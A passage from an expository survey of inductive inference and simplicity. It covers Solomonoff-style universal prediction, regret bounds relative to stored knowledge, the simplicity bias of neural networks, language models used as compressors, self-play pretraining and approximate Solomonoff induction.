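Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same thought to programs. Some predictors are inaccessible to everyone, such as one with next year's sports results written into its code, and nobody should worry about doing worse than those. They propose measuring how accessible a predictor is by the length of its shortest program on a computer that can consult everything the learner already knows. They call this knowledge the learner's *information vantage point*.

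The text of *Hamlet*, for example, takes many bits to write out. A compressed file is shorter, a command that downloads the play is much shorter, and for a reader who has a copy, the three words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. Similarly, a very short program can output a complicated scientific theory on a computer with the right textbook in its memory.

Let q be the stored information and M_q(x) the probability that the universal mixture gives to the data x when its programs can consult q. Let p be the code of some rival, and M_pq(x) the probability the mixture would give if its programs could consult p as well. The rival's information about the data is then

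I(p : x) = log₂ (M_pq(x) ÷ M_q(x))

This is the number of bits by which seeing the rival's code would lower the mixture's total loss. The theorem is that

regret against the rival ≤ I(p : x) + a constant

where the constant depends only on the underlying machine. The proof is short. A mixture that can consult the rival's code can simply run it, so by dominance M_pq(x) is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives to x. The regret is the logarithm of the rival's probability divided by M_q(x). Replacing the rival's probability with M_pq(x) turns this into I(p : x), and it may raise the value but can lower it by at most a constant, so the regret is at most I(p : x) plus that constant.

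A rival can therefore win by a large margin only if its code contains information about the data that the store lacks. The older bound depended on the length of the rival's code, so including a million random digits in the code would raise that bound by about a million bits. Random digits carry no information about the data, so they add almost nothing to the new bound.

A further theorem shows that if a short program writes the rival's code, using the store and any number of coin flips, the rival's expected information about the data is at most about the length of that program. Ebtekar and colleagues assume that computers could in principle simulate any physical process, including what engineers do. Under that assumption, an engineer's best predictor gets nearly all its advantage from information she already had.

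This justifies the preference for short programs in a different way. Lattimore and Hutter assumed that the world contains structured problems. Ebtekar and colleagues assume only that there are limits on what people can know and build, and they admit they can't be sure that their predictor will be accurate. They consider guarantees weaker if they assume a computable source, because what people know doesn't limit how complicated the world is.

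They also address the choice of machine. If a learner has access to a better programming language, its interpreter is in the store, and pointing to it takes only a few bits. But they acknowledge that any finite store could be built into the machine instead, which would make their predictor the ordinary universal predictor on a different machine. The predictions therefore still depend on what is in the store, and they recommend filling it with what the learner knows. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" might have a store in which "grue" takes fewer bits than "green". For them, a rival that predicts green would count as having extra information about emeralds, and the theorem would hold just as well.

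### How much the stored information contributes

The rule stays short whatever is in the store, but the guarantee can change enormously. Suppose a program that specifies which substances have a fixed melting point takes 100,000 bits to write on a bare machine, and 50 bits with a chemistry textbook in the store. These figures are invented, but the proportion is probably fair for expert knowledge. Without the textbook, the predictor may fall 100,000 bits behind a chemist before it catches up; with the textbook, it may fall only 50 bits behind. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the textbook. Norton could accept this whole calculation, because the facts that license inductions about bismuth are now in the store.

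Some of the stored information only saves work. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that researchers derived much modern software from mathematical reasoning and old data, so a learner in 1960 with unlimited computing power could in principle have derived it. They suggest that perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but they leave open how much of that design is a historical accident. Nobody in 1960 could have derived the images from later telescopes or the politics of the following decades. A learner with limited time needs both kinds of information, and because the theorem doesn't account for running time, it can't measure the value of the saved work.

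A larger store of information isn't always more useful. Borges imagined a library containing every possible 410-page book. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that it would be useless, because directions to any particular book would be as complex as the book itself.

It also matters whether past observations go into the store or into the sequence. If the data so far are a million 0s, the universal mixture assigns almost all its probability to another 0. If those 0s are in the store and a new sequence begins, the probability of a 1 stays above some fixed positive number, however long the record is, because programs that predict a 1 are judged only on the new sequence. Some of the confidence that the future will resemble the past thus comes from treating them as one sequence, a choice that itself needs the kind of justification Hume asked for.

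The theorem also covers only log loss, which lets a predictor hedge. Suppose instead that the universal predictor has to choose 0 or 1 each time and is scored by its number of mistakes. Putnam's recipe then gives a sequence on which it is wrong at every step, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. One of these rivals therefore makes far fewer mistakes, even though both contain practically no information about the data. No program can generate this sequence, so it may never occur in practice. Ebtekar and colleagues speculate that a different bound could exclude such cases, but they haven't proved one.

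They do think their ideal can guide research. Some image classifiers tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If the universal predictor, given the same information, would also rely on the background, the fault lies in the training data. Otherwise, a better algorithm might avoid the mistake. This is a sensible way to frame the problem, but nobody can run the universal predictor to find out, so Sterkenburg's complaint about guidance still has some force.

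### What is left of the simple core

Despite these objections, induction still has a simple standard, though it is incomplete and no computable method meets it. Ideal prediction can be defined in a few lines, but the definition doesn't specify the machine or the stored information, and that choice largely determines the early predictions. The standard is therefore similar to the model-dependent methods that Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe, which work well when the user supplies a good model.

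Putnam's argument rules out a simple learner that masters every computable pattern, but nobody needs a learner to master them all. A short training procedure could still succeed at almost everything people care about. The theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues is consistent with a learner that starts with little code and learns from a vast amount of human writing. Such a learner would have broad abilities, though much of that breadth would come from the writing.

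A system can have a very short description relative to everything people know and still reason by a different method in every subject, so none of this is evidence for a simple mechanism. In one of Ebtekar and colleagues' examples, a short program downloads a programming language, software packages and datasets, and assembles them into a state-of-the-art predictor. The program is short only because the things it downloads already exist, and the resulting predictor could be made of thousands of unrelated tools.

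## Whether neural networks generalize because they favour simple functions

Unlike the universal predictor, which nobody can run, a neural network can be trained and tested to see how well it generalizes. Classical theory suggested that large networks would generalize badly, because they often have far more parameters than training examples and so could fit those examples without predicting new ones well. The statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995 why such networks don't overfit. Mingard, Rees and colleagues write in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025) that researchers still haven't agreed on an answer.

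The puzzle became sharper in 2017, when Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the images in CIFAR-10 random labels. Networks could still fit the training data with zero error, as Louis (2025) recounts in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*. With 50,000 training images and ten possible labels, the networks had to memorize about 166,000 bits of noise. Yet similar networks trained on the real labels do well on new images.

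This ruled out the explanation that networks generalize because they can match only a few patterns of labels. Large networks lack that kind of simplicity, which Sterkenburg defended in connection with the Occam bound. Their ability to represent almost any function doesn't explain their success either, since histograms can also approximate any function, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out. Something must lead networks to the few functions that generalize among the huge number that fit the training data. The leading proposal is that networks are biased towards simple functions.

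### Flexible models with a mild preference

On this proposal, the textbook advice to keep a model small when data are scarce is unnecessary. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends a very flexible model with what he calls a *soft inductive bias*, which favours some solutions without excluding any. His main example is a polynomial of high degree, trained to minimize

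misfit to the data + Σ γ^j × w_j²

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient on x^10 costs 512 times as much as an equal coefficient on x. The model therefore draws a straight line through points that lie on one, and uses higher powers only where the data require them.

Wilson shows that a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty of this kind gives sensible curves for structured data and can also fit pure noise perfectly. A Gaussian process, a statistical method much older than modern deep learning, reproduces the result with noisy CIFAR-10 labels. Neural networks are therefore not the only models that can memorize noise and also generalize from real patterns. Wilson also found that a penalized polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as ordinary polynomials of degrees 2 and 15 on three problems, at every training set size.

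Goldblum and colleagues tried the same idea with two image networks. GoogLeNet, the smaller, did better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while a larger vision transformer did better on ImageNet, a much bigger dataset. A weighted combination of the two, with a penalty for relying on the transformer, worked well on both the smaller and larger datasets, so nobody had to choose a network to suit the dataset's size.

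A soft preference can also lead a network to learn a regularity that engineers once built in. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter all over an image, so they treat a cat in the left corner much like one in the right. Vision transformers don't have this constraint, but Wilson reports that after training they can respond to shifted images even more consistently than convolutional networks do.

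Ebtekar and colleagues observe that a flexible model can always fit the training data, but that nothing guarantees it will avoid overfitting unless its preference among functions suits the problem. Their example is a function that rounds each number down to the nearest ten. Its rule is very short, but its graph is a staircase, so a preference for low-degree polynomials would fail badly on it.

### Compressible data and language models

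Goldblum and colleagues argue that a single preference for simple functions suits a great many problems because real data are compressible. They compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes with an ordinary program. When they shuffled the data at random first, the compressed file was 837 megabytes. Much of the saving therefore came from the order of the text.

In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into an image with one feature per pixel, and trained a small convolutional network to predict the labels. Convolutional networks are designed to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but in these images it made no difference which pixels were neighbours. The network still predicted well, and the Occam bound calculated from the compressed size of the trained network was close to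 its actual test error. They conclude that a general preference for simple solutions accounts for almost all of this success. They trained a new network for each table, so the result supports the idea of a simple learner but doesn't show that any one network reasons the same way about flights and advertisements.

They also examined the probabilities that language models give to number sequences. They generated the sequences from formulas built out of addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of its shortest formula. The probability that GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, roughly as under the universal prior, and the largest versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences more probability than the smallest did.

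GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of structured text, so it could have learned this preference from the data. To check, Goldblum and colleagues generated a million ten-symbol sequences from untrained versions of GPT-2 with random weights. Here they measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, which is 1 for 0000000000 and 2 for 0101010101. Even the untrained models produced low-complexity sequences far more often than high-complexity ones.

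The effect of this bias on typical output is tiny, however. For sequences of 100 symbols, the average complexities were:

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest | 46.34 |

With 100,000 sequences from each source, the gap of 0.36 between the untrained models and coin tosses is statistically beyond doubt, but it is less than 1% of the gap between coin tosses and any of the trained models. An untrained model may produce a string of identical symbols many times more often than a coin would, but still too rarely to affect the average much. By this measure, which detects only repetition, language models get nearly all of their preference for simplicity from their training text.

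### Random weights and seven switches

The tests on GPT-3 and GPT-2 show that the models favour simple sequences, but not that this is why they generalize. To find out, researchers have to change the strength of the bias and see whether generalization changes too. Mingard and colleagues did this with a problem small enough to analyse almost completely.

Their networks learned *Boolean functions* of seven inputs, in which each input and the output is either 0 or 1. The seven inputs can be set in 128 ways, so a function can be written as a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The team measured a function's complexity, K, with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding chunks that have already appeared.

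They filled a ten-layer network with random weights, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this 100 million times. The probability of getting a particular function f obeyed a limit of the form

P(f) ≤ roughly 2^(−aK + b)

where a and b are constants. Functions with long compressed descriptions were therefore exponentially rare. (The limit works in one direction only, so a simple function can be rare as well.)

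Earlier researchers had found the same bias towards simplicity but couldn't vary its strength much, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they generalized. Mingard and colleagues used a network whose bias depends on the standard deviation of its random weights. The bias is strong when the standard deviation is 1. As the standard deviation increases, the network becomes *chaotic*, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs can lead to unrelated outputs. This weakens the bias.

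They then chose a target function, trained networks on 64 of its 128 values until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. A learner that picks at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training values does no better than chance. When the target was simple, networks that started with a spread of 1 generalized well, while those that started with a spread of 8 did much worse. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems.

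The surprising part is that the chaotic network still had an enormous bias towards simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Even this was too weak, because complex functions are so numerous. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so if each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel:

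2^K × 2^(−K) = 1

Every level of complexity then gets about the same total probability, which is roughly what the team found for the network with the narrow spread. If the bias is slightly weaker, so that each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−0.8K), a function of complexity 20 is still 2^64 times as probable as one of complexity 100. But the total for each level is now proportional to 2^(0.2K), so the functions of complexity 100 together get about 65,000 times the probability of those of complexity 20. A network with this bias will usually find a complicated function that happens to fit.

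The strength of the preference therefore matters as much as its direction. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) remark in an earlier version of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that a somewhat weaker bias might still qualify as Occam's razor but lead to much worse performance.

A further experiment makes it less worrying that changing the spread of the weights could affect generalization in ways unrelated to simplicity. The team had a learner choose at random among functions that fitted 100 training values and were no more complex than a set limit. This limit was the learner's only bias. The learner did best when the limit equalled the complexity of the target, and its error grew steadily as the team raised the limit further. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed as the limit rose, which is what Wilson's account of soft preferences predicts.

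Gradient descent contributed little to the bias in this setting. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the probability of each level of complexity before training by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits all m training examples. For ε, they used the error rate of the most accurate functions at that level. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that 1,000 trained networks found. So training produces functions roughly as often as trying random weights until some set fits the data would.

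Larger problems can't be analysed this thoroughly, but the pattern looks similar. On 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a wider spread of starting weights again led to worse generalization. When the team made the target more complex by giving a quarter or half of the digits wrong labels, the strongly biased networks lost much of their advantage.

Mingard and colleagues ask why networks with so many parameters generalize at all. They don't address what makes one good network better than another. They expect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases that the training algorithm introduces, beyond any simplicity bias present before training. That fits the very small simplicity bias of the untrained GPT-2.

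### Why random weights might give simple functions

If the bias exists before training, it must come from the way a network's weights determine the function it computes. Ebtekar and colleagues describe two recent theoretical results that suggest how the bias could arise this way.

Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that in a wide network, a disproportionately large share of the possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could compute. A rough count shows why this is plausible. Suppose a network has 100 hidden units, each with ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and each weight can take 16 values (4 bits). A function that needs all 100 units may require exact values for all 1,100 weights, or 4,400 bits. A function that needs only five units requires exact values for their 55 weights, plus outgoing weights of zero for the other 95 units so that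 they contribute nothing. That makes 150 weights, or 600 bits, and the other 950 weights can have any values. Random weights are therefore far more likely to produce the function that needs five units than the one that needs all 100, even allowing for the many ways to reorder the units.

So someone who tries random weights until the network fits the training data will probably find a function that a narrow network could compute. Other researchers have found in experiments that this kind of random search generalizes well. But a narrow network isn't the same as a short program. Ebtekar and colleagues note that small networks can directly encode small circuits, but they leave open whether the same bias extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training methods.

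The other result, by Arthur Jacot, is about ResNets, networks in which each layer adds a correction to its input. Under certain assumptions, he relates one measure of the overall size of a ResNet's parameters to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. If training kept this measure low, it would favour functions with small circuits. Ebtekar and colleagues say it isn't yet clear that practical training methods keep it low.

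A preference for small circuits would differ from the universal prior, which favours functions with short programs regardless of how long those programs take to run. A program can repeat the same few lines a million times, but a circuit needs separate parts for every step of a calculation, so a function with a very short program may need a huge circuit. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence.

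Transformers have this limitation too. Goldblum and colleagues argue for a single general learner, but they acknowledge that transformers spend a bounded amount of computation on each input and so can't carry out many short algorithms that would generalize well. They cite experiments in which transformers failed on simple problems with recursive structure or learned shortcuts that generalized poorly. Letting a model write out intermediate steps helps, but they note that it can still work with only a finite amount of text at once.

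### When the simplest cue is the wrong one

A preference for simple functions can do harm even when it works as intended. In *shortcut learning*, a network relies on a cue that predicts the labels in the training data but has little to do with the concept people want it to learn. The classifier described earlier, which tells water birds from land birds by the background, is an example. In 2020, Harshay Shah and four colleagues found that networks can rely on the simplest useful cue and ignore more complex ones that predict the labels just as well, which they described as a pitfall of simplicity bias.

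Code lengths show when more data would help. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule based on the background takes 100 bits and a rule based on the bird's shape takes 5,000. The shape is always right, and the background is right in 95% of the photographs. Encoding the exceptions to the background rule takes about 0.29 bits per photograph. With 1,000 photographs, the background rule and its exceptions take about 390 bits in total, far fewer than the shape rule. With 100,000 photographs they take about 28,700 bits, so the shape rule gives the shorter code. But if every water bird in the training data has water behind it, there are no exceptions to encode, and the background rule gives the shorter code however many photographs there are.

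Held-out photographs from the same source won't reveal the problem, for the same reason that no test before Goodman's date *t* can separate green from grue. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes distrusting simple solutions to hard problems, because if nature took millions of years to solve a problem and engineers have worked on it for decades, a trivial solution probably doesn't exist. If a very small network nevertheless does well on some dataset, that is a sign the dataset contains a shortcut.

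This is sensible advice, but it reverses the usual preference for simplicity, and knowing when to do that takes information from outside the dataset, in this case that recognizing birds is hard. Norton would presumably regard that as a local fact about birds and photographs.

### Tasks that need sharper functions

Shortcuts cause errors when the data change. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* that a network's simplicity bias can also be too strong for new cases from the same source as the training data. They changed one small component, the *activation function*, which each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Earlier work had shown that much of the simplicity bias in typical networks depends on ReLU.

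Teney and colleagues learned the shape of the activation function from data. They represented it as about 50 points joined by straight lines, which can form anything from a smooth curve to a jagged one. An inner loop trained a network with the activation function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve predictions on examples the network hadn't trained on. Each round used new random weights and a new division of the data, so that the function would suit the task and not just one network.

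They measured a trained network's complexity by moving in a straight line from one training example to another and adding up the rises and falls in its output. The total is higher for a network whose output keeps rising and falling along the way than for one whose output changes steadily.

On four standard image datasets, ReLU was close to the best activation function found. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a slightly smoothed version much like GeLU, which is already widely used. When it started from a flat line, it ended at wavelike functions that looked nothing like ReLU and performed about as well.

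The result changed when the team used the same images but had the network output the label as a number instead of choosing one of ten categories. A picture of a seven, for example, should produce a value near 7. Networks with ReLU were less accurate at this task. The learned activation functions clearly helped, and the more accurate networks were also more complex. Accuracy and complexity showed no such relationship in the version with categories.

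Standard networks also tend to do poorly on tables, where outcomes can change abruptly between neighbouring values. A shop may be busy on Sunday and quiet on Monday, for example. On 16 tables from real applications, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, which divide the data with a series of sharp yes-or-no questions. Networks with learned activation functions closed the gap, and they sometimes did better than the trees when each column also had its own learned function. The best level of complexity differed between tables, and standard networks already did well on some tables where it was low.

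These results are compatible with the image network's success on tables, because the two teams asked different questions. Goldblum and colleagues showed that a mismatched network predicts far better than chance, and explained this by its bias towards simplicity. Teney and colleagues showed that networks with a different bias often predict better still. Their more complex networks presumably still learned functions far simpler than a typical function that fits the same training data, since almost all such functions are patternless. A preference for simplicity can thus explain why learning works at all on these tables, even if it isn't the best bias for any particular one.

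On one dataset of house-number photographs, networks with learned activation functions and networks with ReLU reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity. Some part of their bias other than complexity must have made the difference, and Teney and colleagues say that researchers have yet to study it.

### One compressor among many

"Simple" has so far meant a short formula, a short repeating block, a string that Lempel–Ziv compresses well, a narrow network, a small circuit or a function with few rises and falls. Something can be simple in one of these senses but not in another. For example, the rule that rounds numbers down to the nearest ten has a short program, but its output jumps at every multiple of ten. A network that learns such a function poorly does so because the kind of simplicity it favours differs from program length. Ebtekar and colleagues, who mostly agree with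 Goldblum and colleagues, therefore ask what the low complexity of real data is relative to.

Mingard and colleagues use Lempel–Ziv complexity as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed, and suggest exploring links between their findings and the optimality of Solomonoff induction. At the end of his survey, Sterkenburg doubts that exploring these links will help. He finds the match between networks and Lempel–Ziv, a popular type of compressor, interesting and possibly significant, but sees little use, or even meaning, in treating that compressor as a proxy for "the" universal prior. Any prior can be read as a code, so every computable predictor favours simplicity in some sense.

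The experiment's small scale strengthens his objection. Each Boolean function is a string of only 128 bits, too short for the invariance theorem to usefully limit how much the string's complexity depends on the reference machine.

Even so, the match with Lempel–Ziv is more than a restatement of the networks' behaviour, because Lempel and Ziv published their compression methods in the 1970s for unrelated purposes. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other complexity measures, and the networks might have matched no such measure. The experiments also show that weakening the bias towards simple functions makes generalization worse on targets that are simple by the same measure. This doesn't follow from the fact that every predictor has some bias.

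Sterkenburg is right that none of this makes the bias universal. He thinks researchers should first identify the bias and then ask which kinds of data it suits. The experiments with activation functions answer that question for a few cases. The bias of ReLU networks suits pictures of digits when the task is to classify them, but it suits the same pictures less well when the task is to output a number.

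## Whether one learner's skill carries across unrelated domains

In most of those experiments, researchers trained a new network for each problem, so the results don't show whether skill at one problem carries over to another. A language model uses one set of trained weights for every subject, but its training data may have covered each subject. To find out how far its skill carries, researchers have to test the model on data unlike anything in its training.

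### A text model that compresses photographs

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used the language model Chinchilla to compress photographs and recorded speech. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and learned mainly from web pages, books and computer code.

Any predictor can compress data with *arithmetic coding*. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The sender keeps the piece for the actual first symbol, divides it in the same way for the second symbol, and so on. For the message "AI", if the predictor gives A a probability of 0.45 and then gives I a probability of 0.6, the interval shrinks to a width of 0.45 and then to 0.27. The final width, p, is the predicted probability of the whole message, and specifying a number inside the final interval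 takes about −log₂ p bits. A receiver with the same predictor can use that number to repeat the divisions and recover the message. The compressed file's length is therefore almost exactly the predictor's log loss.

Delétang and colleagues cut the photographs into greyscale patches of 2,048 pixels, with one byte per pixel, and the speech into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla compressed each piece separately, and its weights never changed. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

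| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| LZMA2, a general-purpose program | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| PNG, designed for images | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC, designed for audio | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |

The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for photographs and 16.4% for speech. Chinchilla beat PNG on images and FLAC on audio. The small transformer more than doubled the size of both the images and the audio, because it predicted text and assigned very low probabilities to the actual bytes.

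Chinchilla's compression improved as it read further into each piece, so it was learning the statistics of photographs and speech from the input, without any change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. It may not have learned much. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and successive sound samples usually have similar values, so a predictor saves many bits just by expecting each byte to be close to the last. PNG and FLAC exploit the same regularity. Delétang and colleagues also can't rule out that some websites in the training data contained images or audio encoded as text, though they think this unlikely.

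These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and each test collection was one gigabyte, so a sender who also had to transmit the model would send about 140 times as much as the raw data. In MDL terms, this is a very poor description of a gigabyte of photographs. The model and compressed data together would be smaller than the raw data only with terabytes of data.

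The transfer also depends on scale. A version of Chinchilla with one billion parameters compressed photographs to 62.2% of their original size, worse than PNG. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) describes small transformers trained on the raw bytes of text, images and audio, separately and in every combination. The best result on new audio was 49% of the original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. But none of these small models beat the standard compressors on a medium missing from their training data.

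Chinchilla is therefore evidence for a simple learner, because it was trained only to predict the next piece of text, and its skill extended to media its developers had not targeted. It is hardly evidence for a simple mechanism, since 70 billion parameters have room for many separate tricks.

### Learning from random programs

People write about nearly everything they do, so enough training text will include traces of many domains, which could explain a model's skill across them. Some researchers have ruled out this explanation by training networks without any human data.

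Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks to predict the output of randomly generated computer programs. If each training sequence comes from a task drawn with a fixed probability, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the mixture that weights each task by that probability. When the tasks are programs with Solomonoff's weights, this mixture is the universal prior, and a large enough network with perfect training would approach it. But the programs ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and the networks received at most 256 symbols of output, so the target was a computable approximation, which Putnam's recipe can defeat.

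Grau-Moya and colleagues first checked whether networks can learn to act like such a mixture. They used a family of random sources for which the exact Bayesian predictor is known, and trained networks directly on the sources' output. Their largest transformer's predictions were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayesian predictor. But on sequences four times as long as those in training, the transformers failed, while LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, did better.

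This failure is some evidence that the transformers had not learned a simple mechanism. The ideal rule is the same at symbol 1,000 as at symbol 200, so a network that had learned it in a general form should have worked at later positions too. But the failure might have a narrower cause. A transformer has to keep track of each symbol's position, and these had not been trained on positions beyond 256.

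The networks trained on random programs transferred only slightly to other problems. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or doing arithmetic, the transformers did better than guessing, but Grau-Moya and colleagues call the gain in accuracy small. One reason is that most random programs do nothing interesting. A random program could in principle print something as complex as the works of Shakespeare, but such programs are too improbable to ever be sampled.

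They remedied this by choosing some instructions more often than others, which produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They had proved that the mixture remains universal when programs are drawn with any computable set of probabilities, provided that every program has some chance of appearing and that a program's probability approaches zero as its length grows. The theorem doesn't specify which probabilities are best, however, just as the definition of the universal prior doesn't specify a reference machine.

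In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) extended the approach to real data. Models trained on the output of random computations could learn in context on a variety of datasets, and larger models did so better. Further training on real data then went faster and led to better generalization.

### Two networks that start from nothing

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to search for useful programs. Two transformers start with random weights. The *generator* writes programs in a minimal programming language, and running them produces sequences of bytes. The *learner* trains on those sequences by predicting each next byte. The generator then gets a reward for each program and becomes more likely to write programs like the ones that scored well.

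Everything depends on the reward. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a generator can satisfy that by adding random bytes, which teach nothing. They settled on a measure of whether an output continues what the learner has recently been learning:

reward = | Σ P_i × g_i × d_i |

The sum runs over the learner's weights. Here g_i is the slope of the learner's loss on this output with respect to weight i, d_i is how far that weight has moved over the second half of training so far, and P_i is a scaling factor from the training algorithm. If the learner has already mastered a pattern, the slopes are close to zero. If the output is noise, the slopes are large but unrelated to the direction in which the weights have been moving, so the terms tend to cancel. A program scores highly when its output is still difficult for the learner and learning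 it would move the weights in the direction they have recently been moving.

Neither network ever trained on natural data. Cowsik and colleagues then measured the learner's loss on web text, photographs, speech, melodies, DNA, computer code and formal mathematics, all written as bytes. On each kind of data the loss fell predictably as they used more computing power C, along a curve of the form

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

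where E is a floor that the loss approaches but never passes. An exponent α of 0.123, the value for web text, means that ten times as much computing removes about a quarter of the remaining distance to the floor. Other researchers have fitted similar curves to models trained directly on each kind of data:

| Test data | Exponent with self-play | Exponent with direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048 to 0.099 |
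| Photographs | 0.145 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Speech (8-bit) | 0.260 | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |

The exponents are similar, but they measure only how quickly the loss approaches its floor, which should be higher for self-play. Cowsik and colleagues explain this by dividing what a predictor needs into two parts. *Universal structure*, such as copying, recursion and nesting, appears in many kinds of data. *Contingent information*, such as the spelling of English words or the date of a battle, is specific to one world. Self-play can supply only universal structure. This matches Ebtekar and colleagues' framework, in which a learner's stored knowledge of the world has to come from the world.

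The learner also picked up new tasks from examples in its input. It became almost perfect at reversing strings, looking up paired items, and a task that requires tracking a stack of symbols. It also learned to find the larger or smaller of two numbers and to add them. On addition, it first predicted the most common bytes, then copied earlier bytes. After several confident mistakes, its predictions became very uncertain. From about the fourth example it added the lower four binary digits correctly, and by the eighth it had the upper four as well.

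A short procedure with no examples from any domain produced skill that carried over to several of them, which is strong evidence for a simple learner. The addition task is evidence against a single simple mechanism, because the learner seemed to try a series of separate strategies, dropping each one when it failed. These results don't show whether it had one general way of choosing among them.

In the same paper, Cowsik and colleagues trained another set of learners on programs drawn at random, with short ones favoured, much as in Solomonoff's definition. These learners improved far more slowly with added computing power than the self-play learners did, and they showed little sign of learning in context. Among 164 million random programs, the only recognizable mathematical sequences were arithmetic ones like 1, 3, 5, 7. The self-play generator had found geometric sequences by round 256 and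 Fibonacci numbers by round 512. Its advantage came mostly from choosing programs according to the learner's own progress. A short definition of ideal prediction therefore does not by itself provide an efficient way to train a learner.

Several limits affect how far the result generalizes. The largest models had fewer than 25 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla. The learners never trained on natural data, but Cowsik and colleagues did use their loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. This let a little information about those domains into the procedure, but it can't easily explain the results on photographs or melodies. They also chose the reward after trying several, so the procedure involved some human judgment.

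### What survives when the predictor is only approximate

Solomonoff's guarantees apply to the exact mixture, and a trained network at best comes close to it. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much of the guarantee survives. Let ξ be the ideal mixture and ρ the trained network. Suppose that on sequences drawn from ξ, the network's expected total log loss is at most η bits above the ideal. If a task has weight w in the mixture, the network's expected total squared error on that task is at most about

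1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The first term is essentially Solomonoff's bound, and the second accounts for approximation error. For a task with a 20-bit program, w is about one in a million, so the ideal predictor's total error is at most about 14. Even when η is only 0.01, the bound for the network is about 11,500.

A short construction shows that the second term is unavoidable. Choose a sequence whose opening has a probability of one in a million under ξ. Let ρ agree with ξ everywhere, except that after this opening it predicts 50% for each of the next 10,000 symbols. Each of those predictions adds at most one bit of loss, and the opening occurs in one in a million sequences, so the expected extra loss is at most 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.01 bits. A test of average loss would barely detect this difference. But the chosen sequence always has this opening, so each of the 10,000 predictions adds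 1/2 to its squared error, for a total of 5,000.

By contrast, if tasks turn up with the same probabilities as in training, the network's average extra squared error is at most 0.69 × η, or about 0.007 here. The two results are consistent because a task with a weight of one in a million adds almost nothing to an average, however badly the network does on it.

Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why learned predictors do well on benchmarks overall but can still do badly on rare tasks. It explains well how even a network that closely approximates an ideal general reasoner can have uneven ability. It is less clear whether it explains the failures of actual language models, since their errors may not be nearly small enough. A network that falls short by 0.01 bits on every symbol has an η of 100 after 10,000 symbols, and even the bound on its average extra error is then about 69.

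They also prove an intermediate result, useful to developers, in which the guarantee for a particular domain depends heavily on how much of the training data comes from it. If a family of tasks makes up one thousandth of the training data and η is again 0.01, the network's average error on that family is at most about 28 above that of an ideal predictor designed for the family. If a developer raises the family's share to a tenth and keeps η the same, the limit drops to about 3.

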